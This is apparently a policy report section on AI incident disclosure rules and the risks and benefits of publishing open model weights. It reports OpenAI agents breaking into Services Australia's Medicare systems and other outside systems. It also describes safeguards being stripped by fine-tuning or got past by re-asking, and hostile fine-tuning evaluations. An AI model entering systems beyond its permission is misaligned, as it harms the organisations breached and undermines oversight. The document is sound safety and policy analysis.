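Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that sharing partial information sooner would have been better. Security was a poor reason for the delay. A private warning would have let Services Australia close the hole earlier without revealing anything to attackers, and OpenAI could have given the public the details later.

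SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, as well as models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the known facts, the agent got past Australia's defences without causing such harm or deceiving its developer in that way. Even if the incident had qualified, the developer would have had 15 days from discovery to report it to California's emergency office. The law lets officials pass reports to state and federal bodies but does not mention foreign governments.

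The EU code comes closer, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines did not cover the takeover of the wiki. The Medicare break-in is more likely to be covered, though lawyers could dispute whether a breach with no known victims was serious, or whether the code applied to an internal model. Even if the code required a report, it would have gone to Brussels.

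OpenAI has since written its own disclosure rules. On 16 September it admitted that its earlier disclosures of misbehaviour by its models had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. But Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports no fixed timetable for complex cases. These include cases affecting a third party, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, so the Medicare breach would have had no deadline.

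The most helpful rule would have been a duty to notify the organisation whose system an agent has entered, along with its national cyber security agency, even if no one was harmed. EU privacy law already gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. If the same limit had applied here from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. Naming the recipient matters too, because OpenAI wrote to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

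Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery may tempt a company not to look for breaches. Australia could not have relied on its own defences either, since Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A law would also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do during training and testing. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents.

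After an affected organisation has been notified, someone still has to tell the public. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that it generally withholds their names where needed to protect them, leaving them free to come forward. An organisation with an unrepaired weakness has a good reason to stay silent, but one that has repaired it may stay silent out of embarrassment. The public learned from newspapers that the agents' activity had affected the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A notification law could let a public body keep a breach confidential while it repairs the weakness, then require it to publish an account by a fixed date.

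## What publishing weights allows and what it gives up

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without asking anyone, whereas disclosure rules give them only the developer's account of it. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see what people do with it.

### What an outsider can do with the weights

A paying user of a closed model can already run many tests for bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) put 14 models in the role of a recruiter and tested each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, but favoured neither group by 2026.

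An audit of one version of a model reveals little about the next, and the developer of a closed model decides how long each version stays available. If a job applicant sues an employer over a rejection from 2023, the model used to screen her may no longer be available outside the company that developed it. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the file and repeat the audit years later, and a critic can check the result on an identical copy. The employer still has to keep a record of the instructions it gave the model, because those also affect the result.

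Access to the weights also lets an auditor examine a model's calculations as it runs. When the model processes a loan application, each stage of the calculation produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These change with the text, while the weights stay fixed. Some patterns in the activations correspond to concepts such as gender, which a model can infer from indirect clues when an application does not state it.

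Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used these patterns to audit open-weight models:

1. They ran sentences with masculine and feminine associations through a model and found the direction in which the activations differed.
2. They gave the model a loan application that did not state the applicant's gender.
3. They pushed the activations towards "male" or "female" by varying amounts, leaving the text alone.
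4. They measured how much the model's rating of the applicant changed with each push. The slope of that change is the sensitivity score.

An ordinary test, which changed only the stated gender, found a gap of less than one percentage point in how Meta's Llama 3.1 rated men and women as credit risks. The internal test gave a score of 5%, and a push towards "male" made a bad rating more likely. The two tests differed more for Saul, a model trained on legal texts. The researchers asked it to convict or acquit defendants based only on something the defendant had said. Conviction rates for speakers of African American English and mainstream white English differed by less than three percentage points, but the internal test gave a score of about 20% towards convicting Black defendants.

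The scores measure a model's reaction to an artificial push, so 20% does not mean that Saul would convict 20% more Black defendants. They are also imprecise. When Cyberey and colleagues derived the pattern for race from a different set of texts, Saul's score fell to about 5%, though its direction stayed the same. The ordinary test's result reversed when the prompt stated each defendant's race outright, with Saul convicting Black defendants almost 15 points less often than white ones. The internal test is best treated as a warning that a model can detect race and act on it, and as a reason for the auditor to look harder for unequal outcomes.

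Someone who has the weights can also try to correct the bias. Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but the company decides what can be changed, and customers normally cannot edit the activations. These limits matter because closed models can be biased too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that models that had looked fair in simple hiring tests began to favour Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Differences in interview rates reached 12%, in closed models such as GPT-4o as well as in open ones.

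In the open models, Karvonen and Marks found the activation patterns for race and gender and, each time the model ran, moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps between groups to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by up to 3.7% for Gemma 3. Because the method leaves the weights unchanged, it takes less computing than retraining and is easier to undo. An employer with the same access could also use it to strengthen a bias.

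People can run an open-weight model on data that they are unwilling or not allowed to send to its developer. OECD's *AI openness* gives health care and national security as examples. An open-weight model also makes it easier for a bank in the European Union to avoid sharing the ethnic data it uses for bias testing with any other party, as Article 4a requires. However, the largest open models need specialised hardware, and a small hospital that rents it from a cloud company has to trust that company with its records.

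### What the weights leave out

Many developers publish a model's weights without the training data or much of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and that calling such a release "open source" often overstates its transparency.

An auditor who finds that a model gives women's CVs lower ratings cannot tell from the weights whether it learned this from old hiring records, the web at large or the people the company paid to rate its answers. If the model does well on a safety test, she cannot be sure that it was not trained on the same questions. Researchers can sometimes extract memorised passages from a model, which is good evidence that those passages were in the training data, but failing to extract a passage does not prove that it was absent. Memorised passages may also contain personal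 details, and publishing the weights makes those details permanently available to strangers.

The weights also do not show how a finished product behaves. A chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and often a search tool, all of which affect how it treats people. The weights contain no information about who uses the model or how that use affects them.

A developer can fill some of these gaps by publishing more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself.

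### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. By their count, it had more than three million downloads a month. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but nobody would have had to install it. Websites such as Hugging Face can make a faulty model harder to get by removing it, but existing copies keep working.

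Supporters of open release accept that open-weight models have no "kill switch". Hedlin (2026) acknowledges this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, where he also calls for the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on such models.

The developer also can't see how people use the model once they run it themselves. This keeps a hospital's patient records private from the company, but it hides a criminal's requests as well. Researchers can sometimes tell that one model is an altered copy of another, which helps them track its spread, but the technical methods they use don't reveal what people do with it in private.

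Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a licence is a weak way to control how people use them. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, according to Özcan and colleagues.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. The filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, which whoever runs the model can leave out. Refusals are part of the model, but fine-tuning can remove them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added protection, and found that fine-tuning could break the safeguards of every one. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also break safeguards by accident, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

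### Safeguards meant to survive release

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to remove this knowledge from finished models, with little lasting success. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these defences often claim their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred.

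In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning much about the biology behind biological weapons while keeping it normal in other respects. Because a test of real weapons knowledge would be hazardous, they tested it with a public set of questions on related subjects, such as the genetics of viruses.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, a program picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect biological vocabulary. The strict filter dropped all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A milder filter also dropped them all in the main stage, but in the last stage it passed them to a second program, which kept the ones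 it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The best earlier defences the team tested withstood less than a tenth of that.

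It is unclear how much protection this gives. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because someone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The fairly harmless collection they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions, and a truly dangerous one should be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the difficulty would be a poor defence against a government with its own laboratories.

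Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could use an answer contained in a passage they were given. A second defence, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. They reply that someone who can find the right text needs the model less. That is true of a single fact, but a model might still help a novice to understand a difficult paper or connect several papers.

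The experiment also used models much weaker than the leading open ones, and its multiple-choice questions measured factual recall, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Filtering seems to work for specialised facts that appear in few documents, but other teams found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to provoke into producing it. Bias is probably hard to filter out too, because a model can pick it up from all kinds of ordinary text. Policymakers therefore have little reason to expect a filter that removes dangerous biology to make a model fairer as well.

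Rathi and Radford (2026) later improved the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, so a harmless article could lose one hazardous phrase and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a 30th.

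The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, which partly addresses the worry about small experiments. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, fewer than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models also needed less retraining, relative to the computing power used to train them, to learn what had been filtered out. Filtering also slightly damaged the models' knowledge of biology, which Rathi and Radford had wanted to preserve.

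Casper and colleagues report a less encouraging result for a leading model, gpt-oss, where one attempt to filter training data proved ineffective, perhaps because of how its developers did it. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence depend on much the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software flaws would be of little use to the people who repair them.

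Developers could at least test their safeguards before release, because any weakness becomes permanent once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Access for auditors without publication

An auditor needs to use the weights but doesn't need to own a copy. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for alternatives to open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), suggesting that developers could get many of the same benefits through staged release and special access for researchers.

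| Arrangement | What an auditor can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept available | Repeat tests of a model's answers on a fixed version | The auditor cannot see activations |
| Remote research service | Study activations, or fine-tune a copy, on the developer's computers | The developer can watch or refuse experiments, and private data must leave the auditor's hands |
| Secure room | Examine the weights, and possibly the training data, under supervision | Few people can take part, and somebody must check what they take out |
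| Weights under contract | Do almost anything, on the auditor's own machines | A single leak amounts to publication |
| Split model | Run and alter one part, while the rest stays on the developer's computers | It is slow, and outsiders may be able to reconstruct the hidden part |

A remote service could have supported the audit by Cyberey and colleagues, which needed access to the models' activations and a way to change them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, already lets researchers run such experiments over the internet on large open-weight models it hosts. A company could offer the same service for a closed model, but it would have to limit how much internal data each user could download, since enough of it might help someone copy the model.

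Auditors would mainly lose independence, because the company under examination would control the computers, see which faults they were looking for and could turn them away. It might also give them a better-behaved model than the one it sells. A regulator could reduce these problems by running the service itself and checking that the weights match those in the commercial product, but its copy of the weights would be another target for thieves.

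Auditors can learn more in a secure room than from published weights. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse confidential records on supervised premises, and an AI company could show auditors its training data and internal test results in the same way. That would help them find out where a bias came from, which they cannot do from the weights alone.

Split models, in which the developer publishes some of the weights and withholds the rest, are less ready for use. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. Developers could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that people can run the model only with the developer's cooperation. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but leading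 models have many billions.

Developers can also restrict access to a model before publishing its weights. If a company first offers fine-tuning on its own computers, it can see how people try to change the model and cancel the release if the results are alarming. This only catches dangers that appear before the release. People may find better ways to use a model years later, when the developer can no longer respond.

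Restricted access works better for finding catastrophic risks than for finding bias. A few dozen vetted specialists may be enough to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and keeping the details secret is an advantage. Bias varies with language, country and task, so finding it takes many people with different knowledge. A vetted team in London, for example, could easily miss that a model marks down CVs from Lagos.

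But much of that wider search does not need weights. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias in closed models by sending them prompts, as any customer could. A law could bar companies from forbidding such tests and require them to keep old versions available to auditors for several years. That would preserve much of the audit value of open weights at little risk. Such a law would not help a hospital that is not allowed to send its records to anyone else, or people who want to adapt a model to a language its developer has neglected.

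## Measuring the risk that an open release adds

Publishing a model's weights only adds danger if people can then do harm that they could not have done as easily anyway. Policymakers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release. For one kind of harm over a fixed period, such as a year:

marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the release − probability without it) × severity

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals and kills 1,000 people, and publishing a model would raise the chance to 2.5%. The marginal risk of publishing it is 0.005 × 1,000, or five expected deaths a year. The country already faced the other 20 expected deaths, so they do not count against the release. The marginal risk can be negative if the model helps hospitals repair their software more than it helps attackers break into it. If a release would make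 attacks deadlier as well as more likely, an analyst has to multiply the probability by the death toll separately for the cases with and without the release, then subtract the second from the first.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research written for governments, there is now a high-level consensus that policymakers should judge openness by its marginal risk. There is no agreement on how large that risk is. We can observe what happens with a release or without it, but not both, so the probabilities of harm in the two cases are estimates. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

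The added risk also depends on the baseline, meaning what people could use if the developer kept the weights private. The same model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, less compared with a closed model that has weak safeguards, and none compared with an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded.

### Six steps applied to software flaws

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of their examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

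1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unexpected input to make it fail. They need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, protect their systems in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
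4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer checking her own company's code.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models can improve fuzzers and help explain what a piece of malicious software does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems.
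6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their advantage in tools, that they will pay to use them, and that better models will not shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and defences are weak. The method therefore does not inherently favour openness.

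The researchers also reviewed seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models increased the risk, though the models may still have increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The second limit matters most for catastrophes. Police records can show how often people use image generators for abuse, but there are no recorded AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability.

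### The test in government

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the idea in July 2024, after President Biden asked for advice on open-weight models and the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA considered three options in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option of doing so later.

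NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found that the evidence could not settle whether to restrict access to open models. It recommended that the government collect more evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. Officials would then evaluate that evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. If the risks grew, officials could restrict access or take other measures.

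Under the conditions in NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if:

- open-weight models carry more of it than closed models do
- large general-purpose models carry more of it than smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines
- future open releases would add to it beyond what already published models allow

It makes sense for a government considering a restriction to compare future releases with models already published, because a restriction cannot recall those. But under this comparison, each stronger release makes the next one look less dangerous. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

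The agency also admitted that proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was out. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results reveal little about the next one. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. Waiting for evidence is sensible if a government can act on it when it comes, but for an irreversible release it may come too late. Measuring the lag between closed and open models partly solves this problem, because the abilities of today's closed models indicate what open ones may soon be able to do.

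Much of the report is now out of date. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Models have also become more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capability index. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, scores about 129 on this index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. NTIA's finding that the evidence was insufficient was therefore about models much weaker than those people can download now.

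Governments have started to collect the evidence that NTIA wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models, including open ones.

### Evidence on biological weapons

In 2023 a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alarmed many people in Washington. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. No comparison group tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure marginal risk. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' statements with Wikipedia and found little difference.

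Two studies in 2024 compared language models with the internet as sources of information. Both found that the models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who add that information may not be the main obstacle. An attacker also has to get materials and make experiments work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the only randomised trial of practical laboratory work so far. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76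 with the internet alone (6.6%).

This is better evidence than the classroom exercise, but it doesn't show that the models were useless to novices. So few people finished that the study could have missed a large effect by chance. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with language models cutting the completion rate to almost nothing or nearly doubling it. The group with language models also did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

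The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. It is still relevant to open models because they have since caught up with the closed models of that summer. By January 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, on Epoch's index. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much open models could help a novice at about that time, but a poor guide to later models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

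Safeguards add to the uncertainty about how much risk an open release adds. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. People who run the model themselves can also get around the safeguards it does have.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Researchers can test hacking ability more directly because they can build a computer network for a model to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from beginner level, for someone technically minded, to a level requiring more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts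 at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Attacking one of these, a corporate network, required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model AISI tested. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated corporate network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

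The simulated networks lacked defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance out of the open models, and an attacker might. The safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

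The lag in months also doesn't account for the price of an attack. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker with a thousand possible targets might prefer a cheap model that succeeds occasionally. An open release can therefore add risk even when a closed model is better at hacking.

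Other estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index. Its *Open-weight models* lists several other results, including some from a separate index of hacking ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
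| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show that the gap is steadily narrowing. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's later figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. Public tests may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, if developers trained the open models for those tests. It is safer to conclude that open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months than to predict when they will catch up.

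AISI treats the time that open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, and an early test suggested that the largest jumps might take longer to copy.

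UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes that test. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the two institutes a chance to examine the model first. They used 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, to test how far each model could get towards a working attack. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not block the work. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

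Kimi K3's marginal risk depends heavily on whether a policymaker compares it with earlier open-weight models or with the leading closed models. It was more capable than any earlier open-weight model, so its release gave attackers a stronger tool whose use nobody could monitor. But it had no ability that the leading closed models lacked.

By late October there was stronger evidence that an open model could help attack real software. A fix for a flaw in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would need to click only once.

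Skilled hackers have long studied repairs in this way, so the marginal risk comes from the time, money and skill that the model saves. Epoch's result weakens the 2024 conclusion that the marginal risk was low, because that conclusion rested partly on a lack of evidence that open models could help. The result does not show that criminals have used GLM-5.3 for this purpose. Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, though that protects only people who install updates promptly.

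### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers need to estimate the added risk before they publish a model, while they can still decide not to. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that other developers had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk when an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

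The team imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

1. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused.
2. They trained one version to answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory instructions, with the help of a web browser.
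3. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a browser and common hacking tools.
4. They compared the results with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models but did not substantially advance what those models could do.

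The comparisons had two flaws with opposite effects on the estimated risk. OpenAI gave gpt-oss special training but tested rival open models as released, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by tricking the public version. That assumes o3's safeguards fail completely. A real attacker would have to evade the refusals, and OpenAI could notice the attempt and close the account. To the extent that those obstacles work, the comparison understates the risk that publishing weights adds.

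The tests also mostly used harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scores had margins of error several points wide. Even so, the method measures something more useful than a refusal rate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for hostile fine-tuning of this kind before any open release of a leading model. Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so at least one large developer of open-weight models accepts the principle.

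### The moving baseline

The main objection to OpenAI's approach is that comparing a new model with those already available relies on "a moving target", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of developers can take small steps towards a level of risk that none of them would have accepted in a single step.

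Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1% a year, and 15 successive open releases each raise it by 5% of its current level. The first raises the chance from 1% to 1.05%, and the fifteenth raises it from 1.98% to 2.08%. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases have more than doubled the risk (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

Epoch's index shows how a real series of small steps can add up, though it measures general ability and not risk:

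| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

The ranges of neighbouring models overlap so much that each developer could have argued that its model was not clearly more capable than the last. But the total rise over 11 months was more than nine points. By comparison, Epoch puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship models of August 2025 and April 2026, at about eight points.

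Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to dangerous levels without any clear jump. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

A defender of the moving baseline can reply that it describes the choice a developer faces. If attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and hospitals of the benefits. An attacker also needs only one of several similar models, so adding 5% for every release may exaggerate the total. This reply is persuasive for a near-copy of an existing model, but weaker for one that is slightly better, cheaper or easier to alter than anything before it, as most developers claim their new releases are.

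### Other ways to count

A regulator could compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of 2025. In the example of 15 releases, the assessment of the last one would then show a 108% increase in risk instead of a 5% one. Legislators would learn how much risk open releases had added altogether, which separate assessments can hide.

But a fixed baseline is a misleading guide to any single release. Stopping the fifteenth model would lower the risk only from 2.08% to 1.98%, and its developer could fairly object to being blamed for the other fourteen. The baseline also goes out of date as hospitals improve security or companies that make genetic material screen orders better.

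A cumulative limit would cap the running total. If the regulator allowed a total increase of 25%, it would accept the first four releases in the example, which bring the total to about 22%, and refuse the fifth, which would bring it to 28%. This would stop the gradual climb, but it would also give developers a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance. Foreign developers could use it up too, without asking permission. The regulator would also have to distinguish a 22% increase from a 28% increase, when current tests often cannot detect any difference between two models. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capabilities should change the point at which they stop releasing weights.

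An absolute threshold applies regardless of what others have published. Under such a threshold, a developer would withhold any model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. OpenAI defines "High" capability in biology in similar terms. Part of its case for releasing gpt-oss was that the altered model generally performed worse than o3, which was itself below the "High" level. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models. It should also apply to what an expert attacker could do with the model once its safeguards are gone. The right level would depend on how well a society could withstand the harm, so it could rise as defences improved.

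An absolute threshold is the best of these methods for catastrophic harms because a series of small steps cannot shift it. It is less useful once another developer has crossed it, since withholding a dangerous model achieves little if people can download an equivalent from a competitor. Withholding may still help, because a second model could be cheaper to run or reach people who would not have looked for the first. For less severe harms, comparing a model with existing ones is more reasonable, provided that someone also tracks the total risk. How strictly a government should apply such thresholds, and how it should weigh them against the benefits of openness, depends on its method for ranking the goals.

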